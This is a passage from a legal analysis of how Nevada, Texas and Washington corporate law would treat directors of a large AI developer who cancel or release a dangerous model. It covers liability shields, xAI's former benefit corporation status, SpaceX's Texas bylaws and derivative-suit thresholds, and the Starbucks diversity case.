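The Nevada Supreme Court went further in *In re Newport Corporation Shareholder Litigation* (2022), a case over directors' sale of a technology company for 53% more than its market price. To rebut the business judgment presumption by alleging disloyalty, shareholders must show that self-interest affected a voting majority of the board. If only one director had a conflict, they must show that the conflict was material, that the director hid it, and that a reasonable fellow director would have thought it significant.

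The judges took that test from Delaware decisions, although the legislature has tried to limit Delaware law's influence. Section 78.012 of the Nevada Revised Statutes bars courts from using other states' laws or rulings to supplant or modify the plain meaning of Nevada's laws. Directors may consider other states' rulings, but ignoring them is not evidence of a breach. A Nevada board that cancels a model can therefore disregard the Delaware ruling in *eBay v. Newmark*.

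### Does the shield cover self-dealing?

Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, whose office registers companies, says that the state's liability shield rarely helps directors who enrich themselves. In a brief to the Delaware Supreme Court in the case about Tripadvisor's move to Nevada, he argued that most self-dealing is intentional and so falls within the exception for intentional misconduct. He called descriptions of Nevada as a "no liability" state an academic exaggeration.

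The law professor Michal Barzuza, his main critic, disagrees. In a March 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook*, she quotes state senator William Raggio, who told a committee in 1987 that the bill extended directors' immunity to breaches of the duty of loyalty. He thought this was essential for Nevada to remain a leading state for incorporation. In *Nevada v. Delaware* (2024, since revised), Barzuza adds that the secretary of state's own business website advertises this protection.

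Her main example is *McFarland v. Long* (2017), a suit over the payments company Payment Data. According to the complaint, its executives set their own pay while the only outside director did nothing. Between 2007 and 2012 they took more than $3.14 million out of gross profits of about $7.4 million, and grants of shares helped raise their stake to 54%. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the case because the plaintiff had not shown that the executives knew they were doing wrong.

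Barzuza argues that the rules on access to company documents make this problem nearly impossible to solve. Shareholders must give specific facts about what directors intended, but a listed Nevada company that keeps up with its federal filings doesn't have to let them inspect its records. She concludes that claims survive only if the evidence becomes available some other way.

*Response to Michal Barzuza's Draft Article Nevada v. Delaware* (2026), published by the Nevada law firm McDonald Carano, criticized an earlier version of her paper. The law professor Benjamin Edwards was its main drafter, and Aguilar and the state's governor signed it. It identified quotations that do not appear in the rulings she cited, and cases she had left out, including *Guzman*. It also noted that *McFarland* was an unpublished federal decision in which the plaintiff had disclaimed fraud and relied on Delaware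 law. On access to documents, it replied that holders of 5% of the shares can get a list of shareholders, and that directors may keep more honest minutes if they don't expect plaintiffs to read them.

Its strongest example is *Capital Advisers v. Cai* (2024). A company had made an unsecured, interest-free loan that allegedly used up about 80% of its cash, and one defendant had a personal interest in the loan. The Nevada Supreme Court held that a jury could find self-dealing and waste.

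The two sides use "intentional" differently. Directors who award themselves a contract do so on purpose, but after *Chur* a shareholder must also prove that they knew it was wrong. Barzuza is therefore right that the shield covers some self-dealing for which Delaware directors would have to pay. Her claim that Nevada law "virtually forecloses" shareholder suits goes too far, as these cases from the response show:

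| Company | Complaint | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wynn Resorts | Directors ignored reports that Steve Wynn harassed employees | Judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2018; later $41 million settlement |
| AeroGrow | Unfair price and timing of a merger | Judge refused to dismiss; proposed settlement of about $16 million |
| LQR House | Breaches of duty over governance | Settlements of about $13 million, more than half the company's market value |
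| Workhorse | Derivative claims | $12.5 million from the directors' insurers |
| Franklin Wireless | Breaches of duty | Jury found directors liable but awarded only nominal damages |
| Blink Charging | Derivative claims | Governance reforms and $553,750, mostly for the plaintiffs' lawyers |

The sums are small next to the $190 million settlement that Meta's directors agreed to in 2025 in a Delaware privacy suit. Barzuza attributes the plaintiffs' success in *Wynn Resorts* to a public fight between Wynn and his former wife, a director, because it revealed what the board knew. According to the response, however, the judge relied on many other public sources, including earlier lawsuits, and on allegations of insider trading that were enough by themselves.

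### Studies of Nevada companies

In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Barzuza and the finance scholar David Smith found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30% to 40% more likely than others to have to restate their financial results. That doesn't prove that Nevada law made them careless, since companies with something to hide may choose Nevada.

Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust (2014) tried to separate the two explanations by studying the 2001 change in the law, which also applied to companies already incorporated in Nevada. They found that Nevada companies lost value relative to others after the change. Ofer Eldar (2018), however, found that Nevada law raised the value of small companies with few institutional investors. One plausible reason is that a lawsuit can cost such a company more than it would recover.

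The legal scholar Jens Dammann argued in 2013 that Nevada was less unusual than Barzuza thought, because its protections don't really go beyond what companies can adopt under the American Bar Association's model corporate statute.

None of these studies measured how carefully companies treated the public. They are also a weak guide to a $500 billion AI developer. Nevada has mostly attracted much smaller companies, and the benefit Eldar found applied to companies without large institutional shareholders, whereas such institutions would own much of a developer that size.

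### Takeovers, controllers and removal

Nevada applies the business judgment rule to nearly all takeover defences. The exception, in section 78.139 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, is a defence that obstructs shareholders' right to elect or remove directors. The board must then show that it had reasonable grounds to see a threat and that its response was proportionate, as under *Unocal*. The exception doesn't cover measures that only delay a vote, or rights plans like the one craigslist adopted.

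A Nevada board can therefore refuse a bidder who plans to release a dangerous model, because section 78.139 lets it consider society's interests when it decides whether to resist. It can probably also accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. Barzuza warns that managers could also sell to the lowest bidder to keep their jobs. The response found no authority for her reading. Such a sale would be disloyal, but shareholders would struggle to prove that the managers knew it was wrong.

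In May 2025 Nevada answered Delaware's SB 21 with Assembly Bill 239, which settled the question Pickering had raised about controlling shareholders. Bell, Ben-Tzur and Kristy (2025) explain in *Nevada Amends Corporate Law to Attract Incorporations* that a controlling shareholder now has a single duty, which is not to use undue influence to make a director or officer commit a breach. The duty covers only breaches for which the director or officer is personally liable and which involve a deal that benefits the controller at the other shareholders' expense. Approval by a committee of disinterested directors creates a presumption that the controller did nothing wrong.

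The bill defines a controller as someone with enough votes to elect most of the board. In Delaware, a shareholder with a third of the votes can count as a controller if they also have the power to run the company.

AB 239's voting provision may be the most important one for a safety decision. According to Simpson Thacher, a controller doesn't breach its duty under the law by voting or by indicating how it will vote. If a founder with most of the votes told the directors to release a model or lose their seats, other shareholders would have almost no claim against the founder.

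When a company has no controlling shareholder, its directors are harder to remove in Nevada than in Delaware. Section 78.335 lets shareholders remove a director without cause, but only with two-thirds of the voting power, while Delaware requires a majority. Holders of slightly more than a third of the votes could keep a cautious board in office until the next annual election, when shareholders can decline to re-elect it.

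### Judges and juries

Unlike suits in Delaware's Court of Chancery, damages suits against a Nevada company's directors can go to a jury, as the Franklin Wireless case did in a federal court in California. AB 239 lets a company's articles require that a judge try internal disputes instead. A board that had cancelled a model to protect the public might prefer to keep the jury, since jurors may sympathise with its reasons. But the board would also face a jury if it had released a model that hurt people and then destroyed the company's value.

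Nevada's business judges are elected and also hear other kinds of case, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The legislature wants a dedicated business court and in 2025 approved a constitutional amendment, Assembly Joint Resolution 8, that would allow one. The legislature must pass the amendment a second time, and then, Sullivan & Cromwell note, voters must approve it, so the court is unlikely to open before the end of the decade. Until then, Nevada will have fewer specialist judges and far fewer published rulings than Delaware to guide a board facing an unusual decision.

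### xAI as a benefit corporation

The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) records that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, as an ordinary corporation. The company then became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a Delaware PBC. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, dates the change to April 2023. The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation* relied on a filing from late November.

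According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. This is the general wording benefit corporations use, and it doesn't mention AI or its dangers, whereas Anthropic's charter mentions both advanced AI and responsible development.

Section 78B.150 of the Nevada statutes, reproduced by FindLaw, requires directors of benefit corporations to consider how their actions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment. They must also consider the company's own interests and its ability to achieve its public benefit. They need not put any of these first unless the company has announced that it will give priority to a specific public benefit.

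Under the section, the intended beneficiaries have no claim against the directors, and directors are not liable for damages if the company fails to produce any public benefit. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that the company also had to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and publish a report.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, about a year after adopting it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises an investigation by CNBC, adds that the company had never delivered its annual reports. It made no public announcement. OpenAI was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in OpenAI (2025), a court filing from April of the following year. Musk's lawyer did the same in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) that he filed against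 OpenAI in May. Outsiders learned of the change that August, after more than a year in which the company's opponent and apparently its own lawyer had the wrong idea of its legal duties.

Ending xAI's benefit corporation status changed its directors' duties much more than their freedom. Under that status, they had to consider the public when deciding whether to release a model. Afterwards, section 78.138 of Nevada's statutes still allowed them to consider the public, and to cancel a model for that reason, but they could also ignore the public entirely. No public record shows that the status ever delayed a release. It ended while the company was still private, and xAI later became part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation.

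### The test case in Nevada

Suppose the $500 billion developer is an ordinary Nevada corporation with ten directors, no controlling shareholder and nothing in its articles that increases the directors' liability. The pension fund first asks for the minutes. The company can refuse because it is listed and up to date with its federal filings.

In version A, the fund knows only what the company has announced, none of which suggests wrongdoing, so it loses, as it would in Delaware.

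The two states differ most on Version B. In Delaware, the directors' written statement that they had sacrificed profit for the public was evidence of bad faith. In Nevada, the fund may never see the statement, and if it does, the directors can point to subsection 4. Even if a judge decided that they had given society too much weight, the fund would still have to prove that they knew this was wrong. That would be hard to believe, because the directors could read the permission in the statute. Indemnity is also safer, because Nevada lets a company indemnify any director who is not liable under section 78.138.

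The fund could still ask for an order reversing the cancellation without proving intentional misconduct. It would need to convince a judge that the directors had not acted with a view to the company's interests at all, and then that a court should decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale. The second would be harder, as it is in Delaware.

In version C, two of the ten directors have conflicts, which is less than a voting majority. If they disclosed their stakes in the rival developer, the fund loses. If they hid the stakes and pushed their colleagues to cancel, the fund could rebut the presumption and would have a good case for intentional misconduct. But without board records, it would need a leak, a regulator's report or a securities filing to plead that case. If six directors had disclosed conflicts, a Delaware court could make them prove that the decision was fair. In Nevada, the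 fund would still have to prove that the directors knew the decision was wrong.

### When the board hurries

Suppose instead that the ten directors spend an hour on the safety findings and release the model because a competitor is about to release a similar one. An accident follows, and the company loses $300 billion of its value. The fund now sues over recklessness, but the same statute applies, and even gross negligence does not make the directors liable. Subsection 5 excuses them from treating public safety as the dominant factor. Subsection 6 prevents the victims from suing the board for ignoring them, though they can still sue the company.

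Delaware directors would also usually escape damages for carelessness, but shareholders there could obtain the minutes and sue the officers who had rushed the release. Nevada law also protects those officers.

Directors who had received clear warnings would face a greater risk of liability, though how much greater is disputed. Barzuza argued in an earlier draft that Nevada also excuses "conscious disregard" of a duty, which Delaware treats as bad faith. McDonald Carano's response calls that inconsistent with the 2025 ruling in *Chur* and says no Nevada court has let directors knowingly flout their duties. *Chur* allowed a claim based on regulatory violations, so it helps a plaintiff most when the warning was that release would be illegal. If engineers had warned only that the model was dangerous, the plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that going ahead was intentional misconduct. A state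 law requiring safety tests before release would therefore make Nevada directors easier to sue, as well as exposing the company to penalties.

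## Texas and SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the directors of a Texas corporation are now responsible for xAI's models. Texas had amended its company law on May 14, 2025, when Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 29 (SB 29). The law protects the directors of listed companies from most claims over their decisions. It also lets a company bar all but its largest shareholders from suing on its behalf.

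The legislature wanted to win companies from Delaware. The bill's author wrote in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 29* (2025) that advisers often preferred Nevada to Texas because Texas had fewer decided cases. SB 29 addresses this by putting rules in statute. Texas boards therefore depend less on precedent, but they have few rulings on what the new words mean.

### A bar on the claim itself

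The central provision is section 21.419 of the Texas Business Organizations Code (reproduced by FindLaw). It covers corporations with voting shares listed on a national exchange and any others that opt in. A director or officer "taking or declining to take any action" is presumed to act in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests, and in obedience to the law and the company's governing documents. A claimant must rebut at least one of these presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's powers (ultra vires).

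Much of this resembles Nevada law, but Nevada's test applies only to damages. In Texas, a shareholder without proof of such wrongdoing has no "cause of action" against the director or officer. A shareholder who wants a court to order the release of a cancelled model therefore needs the same proof as one who wants money. The section mentions only directors and officers, so a shareholder might try suing the company instead. That would probably fail, because the complaint would still be that the directors broke their duty.

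The phrase "declining to take any action" protects a board that does nothing after its engineers warn it as fully as one that withholds a model.

The exception for ultra vires acts might let founders make a safety promise enforceable. If a company's certificate of formation (the Texas name for a charter) forbade releasing any model that had failed a particular test, directors who released one anyway would have violated the certificate and perhaps exceeded the company's powers. No Texas court appears to have considered such a clause.

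SB 29 extends the same protection to directors with a personal interest in a contract or transaction. It also lets a company facing a shareholder's derivative claim ask a judge early on whether the directors who will decide how to respond are independent. The judge should normally hold a hearing within 45 days and rule within 75, and the finding stands unless new facts come to light. After cancelling a model, a board could use this procedure to get a ruling on its members' links to rival developers before anyone argued about the cancellation itself.

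### What directors may take into account

Section 21.401 of the Texas Business Organizations Code lets directors consider the long-term and short-term interests of the company and its shareholders, as well as any social purpose named in the certificate of formation. If the certificate names none, the section does not prevent directors from approving an action that promotes a social, charitable or environmental purpose.

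The first permission clearly covers a board that cancels a model for the company's long-term good. A board that knowingly gives up shareholders' profit has less support than it would under Nevada's constituency statute, because the Texas provision says only that section 21.401 does not forbid such a decision. A shareholder could still argue that the ordinary duty of loyalty forbids it. Founders can weaken that argument by naming AI safety as a social purpose in the certificate.

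The uncertainty matters less for liability because of section 21.419. Directors who read section 21.401 and honestly thought it allowed their decision would probably not be found to have committed intentional misconduct.

Texas also has its own form of public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 21.956 of the Texas Business Organizations Code (*Duties of Directors*) requires directors to balance the same three interests as in Delaware, and it protects an informed and disinterested decision in nearly the same words. The main difference is that Delaware does not treat a disinterested director's failure to balance those interests as bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise, whereas a Texas company has to write that protection into its certificate. Section 21.419 would also cover the directors of a listed Texas PBC, so they could make the decision in version B more safely than directors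 of an ordinary Texas corporation. No main developer uses the form. SpaceX is an ordinary corporation, and xAI had given up its Nevada benefit status long before SpaceX bought it.

### The 3% threshold

Section 21.552 lets some companies require a shareholder to own a minimum stake before bringing a derivative suit. The company must be listed, or must have at least 500 shareholders and have opted in to section 21.419. It sets the minimum in its certificate or bylaws, at no more than 3% of its outstanding shares, and shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

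A Texas board can usually use the bylaws to set how hard it is to sue the directors. Section 21.057 of the Texas Business Organizations Code lets directors amend the bylaws without a shareholder vote unless the certificate or the shareholders have reserved that power.

For the $500 billion developer in the test case, 3% is $15 billion. The pension fund's shares were worth $1 billion before the announcement, so it would need fourteen partners of the same size. The fall in the share price doesn't change this, because the rule is based on the number of shares held, and the fund still has 0.2% of them.

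Delaware has no minimum holding for an ordinary derivative suit, and $2 million of shares is enough in a listed PBC. The Texas threshold has no dollar cap, so the stake required grows with the company's value. At a company worth $1 billion, a 3% stake costs $30 million, which a medium-sized investment fund could hold. At a company worth $500 billion, it costs $15 billion, and very few investors have a holding that large.

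### The Southwest ruling

A judge first ruled on the threshold in a case about Southwest Airlines' baggage policy. In 2024 Elliott Investment Management, an activist investor that came to own more than 11% of Southwest, campaigned to change the airline's commercial policies. Southwest settled in October by agreeing to accept directors whom Elliott supported, and later dropped its "Bags Fly Free" policy. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares, objected that management had itself argued, while fighting Elliott, that charging for bags would cost more in lost demand than it earned. Pusey (2026) reports in *Small Shareholder's Big Challenge Falls Flat as Court Upholds SB29* that Gusinsky sent the board a written demand in April 2025, Southwest adopted a 3% threshold two days after Abbott signed SB 29, and Gusinsky sued on July 10.

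In *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*, decided on March 17, 2026, the federal judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed the suit. Gusinsky would have needed about 17 million shares to bring it, according to Sidley's *Texas Corporate Litigation Reforms Take Hold* (2026). Gusinsky argued that the directors had breached their duties by adopting the bylaw to protect themselves after his demand. Kinkeade ruled that a claim for breach of directors' duties belongs to the company, so the bylaw barred this derivative claim too. He thought it just as likely that the directors were responding to the new law as to Gusinsky's demand.

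Gusinsky also relied on the Texas constitution's ban on retroactive laws. Kinkeade held that no suit had been pending when the law changed, because a written demand is not a lawsuit, and that any right the law impaired belonged to Southwest rather than Gusinsky. He dismissed the case with prejudice and would not let Gusinsky recast it as a direct claim.

A board that cancelled a model could follow the same timetable. If the pension fund sent an angry letter, the directors could adopt the threshold that week and be safe from the fund's suit.

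The ruling is limited because it came from a trial court and concerned a plaintiff with a trivial holding. Gusinsky also abandoned his arguments that SB 29 conflicts with federal law and that it violates the Texas constitution's open courts guarantee. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) predicts that open courts challenges will now be even harder, but Kinkeade did not decide that question. The law firm wrote a brief supporting Southwest and advised SpaceX on its share offering. A suit by a pension fund that had lost $120 million, with lawyers who argued the point fully, would be a better test.

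### Records, proposals and the Business Court

Reaching 3% is harder if shareholders cannot find one another or learn what the board did. SB 29 excludes e-mails, text messages and social media from the records that shareholders can inspect, unless a particular message affects an action by the company. A listed company can also refuse a request that it reasonably links to a lawsuit it expects the shareholder to bring. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing normally gives that suspicion as the reason for a request in Delaware, but in Texas the same explanation could give the company a reason to refuse.

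The shareholder can still obtain documents through ordinary discovery once a suit is under way, or ask a judge to order their release. But section 21.419 requires the shareholder to state specific facts about fraud or misconduct from the start, which is difficult without the documents.

In *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights*, Christina Sautter and Aditya Baheti (2026) argue that pooling shareholders' holdings to meet the threshold, the usual answer to its critics, does not work in practice. They point out that brokers hold most small investors' shares in the brokers' own names, so the company controls the main ways of identifying the owners. This is a smaller problem for a pension fund, which can identify large institutions from their public filings. The fund would have more trouble persuading them to join, since big asset managers rarely bring derivative suits.

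Another provision, section 21.373, lets a listed company restrict shareholder proposals, the resolutions that investors put to a vote at the annual meeting. A proposer must have held $1 million of shares, or 3%, for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes on the proposal. If the pension fund wanted to propose, for example, that the company publish its safety evaluations, it could easily meet the ownership requirement but would have to pay for a campaign to solicit votes. Federal rules currently give small investors a cheaper route, but on September 16, 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, proposed to rescind them. Sautter and Baheti warn that other states may copy Texas if the SEC rescinds the rules.

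Under SB 29, Texas companies can also require internal disputes to be heard only in Texas courts and can waive jury trials. Those courts include the Texas Business Court, a specialist court that opened in 2024 and competes with Delaware's Court of Chancery. A jury waiver in the bylaws binds anyone who buys shares after the company adopts it, even without a signature. The waiver would spare a reckless board from having to justify itself to a jury, but it would also deny a cautious board the chance to explain to one why it had protected the public.

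### How SpaceX uses the law

SpaceX adopted nearly everything that Texas allows. Its bylaws require shareholders to hold 3% of its shares to bring a derivative suit, the highest threshold the state permits. Based on the share counts in its June 2026 prospectus, that is about 392 million shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price of $135 and equal to about 70% of the shares the company was selling to the public. The 3% is measured against all shares, including Musk's, so the other shareholders would together need about 5.6% of the shares he doesn't own. Funds connected with Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, hold about 503 million shares and could qualify by themselves, but they are unlikely to sue the board he sits on.

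Tesla, Musk's car company, has adopted the same threshold. Sautter and Baheti estimate that meeting it at Tesla takes about $42 billion in stock, and note that the median American family that owns shares directly has about $15,000 in total.

Musk's position depends more on the certificate of formation than on SB 29. He was to hold about 46% of SpaceX's shares after the offering but 82.4% of the votes, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, and Musk owns more than 90% of that class. Removing him as chairman or chief executive requires a majority of the Class B votes, so in effect he would have to agree. He can remove the other directors without cause by signing a written consent, without calling a meeting.

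| What an outside shareholder might want to do | What SpaceX's rules require |
| --- | --- |
| Bring a derivative suit | 3% of all shares, about $53 billion at the offer price |
| Put a proposal to a vote | $1 million of shares or 3%, held for six months, and solicitation of holders of 67% of the votes, which must include Musk |
| Call a special meeting | At least 50% of the shares entitled to vote on the matter |
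| Remove a director | A majority of the votes, or of the Class B votes for directors elected by that class |
| Sue over a misleading statement | Any number of shares, but no class action and no jury |

The last row concerns federal securities law, which applies to SpaceX even though it chose Texas. But SpaceX's bylaws control where and how shareholders can bring claims under that law.

Every SpaceX shareholder dispute goes first to the Texas Business Court. If a court makes a final ruling that a dispute can't be sent there, it goes to private arbitration in Houston. If a court finds the arbitration clause unenforceable, the case goes to a federal court in Houston, or failing that to a state court there. Shareholders can't bring a class action at any stage unless the company agrees. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) suggests that the ban on class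 actions may matter more than the arbitration clause, because it applies even if the clause is unenforceable.

Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains the purpose of this arrangement in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main law against securities fraud, so the Business Court must turn those claims away. They then go to arbitration, where federal law strongly supports bans on class actions. Claims over the prospectus, which fall under a 1933 law, stay in the Business Court, where a class-action ban is easier to attack. Manesh thinks SpaceX could build this system only by leaving Delaware.

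Class actions matter because most investors lose too little to sue alone. If a false statement about a model cost 100,000 people $1,000 each, the total loss would be $100 million, but no sensible investor would hire lawyers to recover $1,000.

SpaceX needed a change in federal policy as well as a Texas charter to adopt mandatory arbitration. On September 17, 2025, the SEC concluded that mandatory arbitration clauses do not conflict with federal securities law, according to the National Law Review (2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the decision one of the first steps towards making "IPOs great again". SpaceX was the first major company to use the policy when it listed.

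The clause is untested, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect challenges in court. They also warn that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The bylaws address this by suspending all but the first claim when more than three similar ones are filed, though Manesh notes that the outcome of the first would not bind the other claimants.

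SpaceX's bylaws let a court review an arbitrator's award for legal errors and clear mistakes of fact, although a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that arbitration would remove the right to appeal. Manesh calls the review provision a gamble because Texas arbitration law allows such a review, federal arbitration law does not, and nobody knows which will apply. The parties must file their papers in any such review under seal, as far as the law permits. Evidence about an unsafe model could therefore be presented in an arbitration without reaching the public.

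### The pension funds' objections

On May 13, 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California Public Employees' Retirement System wrote to SpaceX to object to the permanent extra votes, the limits on removing Musk, the arbitration clause, and Texas's barriers to derivative suits, according to The Texas Lawbook. They were also unhappy that SpaceX would claim exemptions from stock exchange rules on board independence, and that Musk was chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer while running several other companies.

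The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, followed on June 9 with *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The council asked SpaceX to sell a single class of voting shares, or at least to end the extra votes within seven years. It also asked the company to drop the arbitration clause and the 3% threshold.

The letter also covers conflicts of interest, which bear on safety decisions. SpaceX's certificate gives up the company's claim to certain business opportunities that its directors come across, so directors can pursue ventures that compete with it. Under these terms, a director can hold a stake in a rival AI developer without breaking any rule. The council also pointed to extensive dealings between SpaceX and Tesla.

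SpaceX priced its shares two days later. The offering raised a record $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). Investors had access to the terms, so their decision to buy is some evidence that they did not consider them ruinous. It is weaker evidence that they approved, because many wanted a share of Musk's businesses and could not buy one on other terms.

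### The defence of the Texas model

Supporters argue that derivative suits mostly benefit lawyers. Gibson Dunn's brief for the US Chamber of Commerce and the Texas Association of Business described plaintiffs with "a near infinitesimal interest in the company" who impose the cost of meritless cases on everyone else. They can point to Gusinsky, who owned 0.00002% of Southwest. The airline told the court that his name was on more than 30 shareholder lawsuits. Pusey reports that his 100 shares were worth about $2,400 when he complained and $4,752 by the end of January 2026.

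A large investor can also change a company's policies without suing, as Elliott did at Southwest Airlines by threatening to replace the board. If shareholders can vote directors out, a legislature can reasonably decide that lawsuits over baggage fees are not worth their cost. The same reasoning applies to lawsuits over a cancelled AI model, and it supports leaving safety decisions with boards.

The argument fits SpaceX badly, because shareholders there who can't sue can't vote the directors out either. It also supports barring Gusinsky from suing better than it supports barring large investors. A 0.1% requirement would have stopped him and let the test-case fund through. The 3% rule excludes a fund with $1 billion at stake, which is not an infinitesimal interest.

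Sautter and Baheti cite India as a warning. Indian law gives shareholders many rights but reserves them for those with large holdings. In 2016, Tata Sons, which controls India's largest business group, removed Cyrus Mistry as chairman. His family was the company's largest minority shareholder, yet it had to litigate in several forums over whether it owned enough shares to bring a complaint. India's experience is at best a rough guide for Texas, because their rules and courts differ in many other ways.

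### The test case when the founder backs the board

Suppose the $500 billion developer is a listed Texas corporation with ten directors, a 3% threshold, and a founder with shares and powers like Musk's. The founder agrees with the board that the model is too dangerous to release.

The pension fund can't start a derivative suit in any version of the case, so no judge would review the reasons recorded in the minutes. The fund probably wouldn't see them either, because the company could refuse its request for records as preparation for a lawsuit. The fund also can't outvote the founder. It can sell its shares, complain in public, or bring an individual securities claim if the company lied about the cancellation.

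If fourteen similar funds joined it, the differences between the three versions would matter. In version A the directors acted for the company, so the claim fails at the first step of section 21.419. In version B the minutes record that the company would have profited from release, which may rebut the presumption that the directors were furthering its interests. The funds would still have to prove intentional misconduct. The directors intended to cancel the model, but they could argue that they believed section 21.401 allowed it. Texas courts have not yet decided whether liability requires directors to know that their conduct is wrong, as it does in Nevada, though the word "misconduct" suggests a similar requirement.

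In version C, two directors who disclosed their stakes in the rival developer would probably be safe from liability, but if they hid the stakes and pressed for cancellation, they might have committed fraud or intentional misconduct. A clause like SpaceX's would excuse them for investing in a competitor, but not for voting to help one.

### The test case when the founder wants the release

Suppose the founder thinks the board is wrong. If he owns 46% of the shares, as Musk does, the fall in the price has cost him nearly $28 billion. He could sign a written consent removing the directors and appointing others, then have them release the model, all in a day and without giving a reason.

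The old directors have no claim to their seats, however good their evidence was. The fund might want to sue to stop the release if it has come to fear what an accident would do to its other investments, but the threshold blocks that suit too. Texas also gives minority shareholders little protection against a controller. In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to recognise a general common-law claim for oppression of minority shareholders.

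The threshold restricts shareholders but not the company, so the new board could have the company sue the removed directors for the $60 billion and use the version B minutes against them. The directors' main protection would be section 21.419, which applies to claims by the company as well as by shareholders. The company would have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond its powers or a knowing violation of law. A disinterested director who had studied the evidence and voted to protect the public should be able to defeat the claim, though perhaps only after a long and expensive case.

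If the released model then causes an accident, the new directors have the same defences, and the fund still has only 0.2% of the shares. Section 21.419 would not protect directors who had knowingly skipped a legally required safety test, but somebody would have to bring the claim. A group of shareholders with 3% could do so, as could a later board, or a trustee if the accident bankrupted the company. Regulators and injured people could pursue the company without owning any shares.

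## Washington, Maryland and other states

Microsoft has been a Washington corporation since 1993. If its board cancelled an AI model, a shareholder's suit would depend mainly on RCW 23B.08.300, which the legislature left unchanged from 1989 to at least 2023. The statute, as published in the Washington State Legislature's *General standards for directors* (2023), requires directors to act in good faith, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in their position, and in a way they reasonably believe to be in the corporation's best interests. They may rely on reports from staff, outside experts and board committees they reasonably trust, unless they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. Directors who meet this standard are not liable for what they did or failed to do.

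Microsoft's directors could therefore cancel a model because their evaluators called it dangerous, or release one because the evaluators cleared it. They would lose the protection if they knew managers had cut the tests short.

Washington's statute on directors' duties doesn't mention customers, employees or the public. A 2007 bill, *An Act Relating to the duties of corporate directors*, would have let directors consider more factors when deciding what is best for the corporation, but the legislature never enacted it. Founders who want more freedom can form a social purpose corporation. Its directors owe the same basic duties, as Justia's *Duties of director* (2023) shows, but they may also give weight to the social purposes named in the company's articles. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, not a social purpose corporation.

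Washington courts defer to directors' judgment unless there is evidence of "fraud, dishonesty, or incompetence", according to vLex's *The Business Judgment Rule*, a legal handbook chapter. The courts define incompetence as a failure to use proper care, skill and diligence. Read literally, that definition lets a plaintiff overcome the deference by showing that the directors were merely careless, whereas Delaware requires gross negligence.

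A company can close most of that gap through exculpation. The Washington State Legislature's *Limitation on liability of directors* lets the articles free directors from liability for damages, except for intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful payouts to shareholders and personal benefits to which they are not entitled. Unlike Delaware's exceptions, these do not include bad faith.

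### The Starbucks case

Starbucks, another Washington corporation, had to defend a decision that its critics considered political. In March 2022 the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group that owned 56 shares worth about $6,000, demanded that the company withdraw its diversity policies. The directors consulted outside lawyers, managers and other experts, and refused. The group then brought a derivative suit to stop the policies. It argued that they broke the law, including the federal civil rights statutes listed in Gibson Dunn's *Washington Judge Dismisses Challenge to Starbucks Diversity Policies* (2023), and that the directors had breached their duties and exceeded the company's powers.

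In *National Center for Public Policy Research v. Schultz* (2023), federal judge Stanley Bastian dismissed the suit with prejudice. A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must fairly represent the other shareholders, and he found that the National Center was pursuing its own political agenda. It had urged investors to vote against every Starbucks director, and two of its proposals had won 1% and 3% of the possible votes. He also found that the complaint gave no facts showing that the board's refusal was uninformed or in bad faith. He wrote that courts have no business involving themselves in "reasonable and legal decisions" by boards, and that unhappy investors could put their money elsewhere.

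An activist who bought a few shares of Microsoft to force the release of a model would probably get the same answer, but the pension fund in the test case would not, because its losses give it an ordinary shareholder's motives. Bastian's treatment of the refused demand is more useful to a cautious board. If the fund demanded the model's release and the directors took advice before refusing, the fund would need specific facts showing that the refusal was careless or dishonest.

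The ruling is less helpful to a board that admits to sacrificing profit, because Starbucks's directors had concluded that keeping the policies was in the company's best interests, which puts them in the position of the board in version A. Bastian did not decide whether the complaint otherwise stated a valid claim, so he never ruled on whether the policies were legal. His decision also does not bind Washington's state courts.

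### Maryland: no duty to take the best price

More than 70% of listed real estate investment trusts are Maryland entities, but none of the main AI developers is. Orlinsky and two others argue in *DEXIT?* that companies leaving Delaware should consider Maryland before Texas or Nevada, mainly because of how it treats takeovers.

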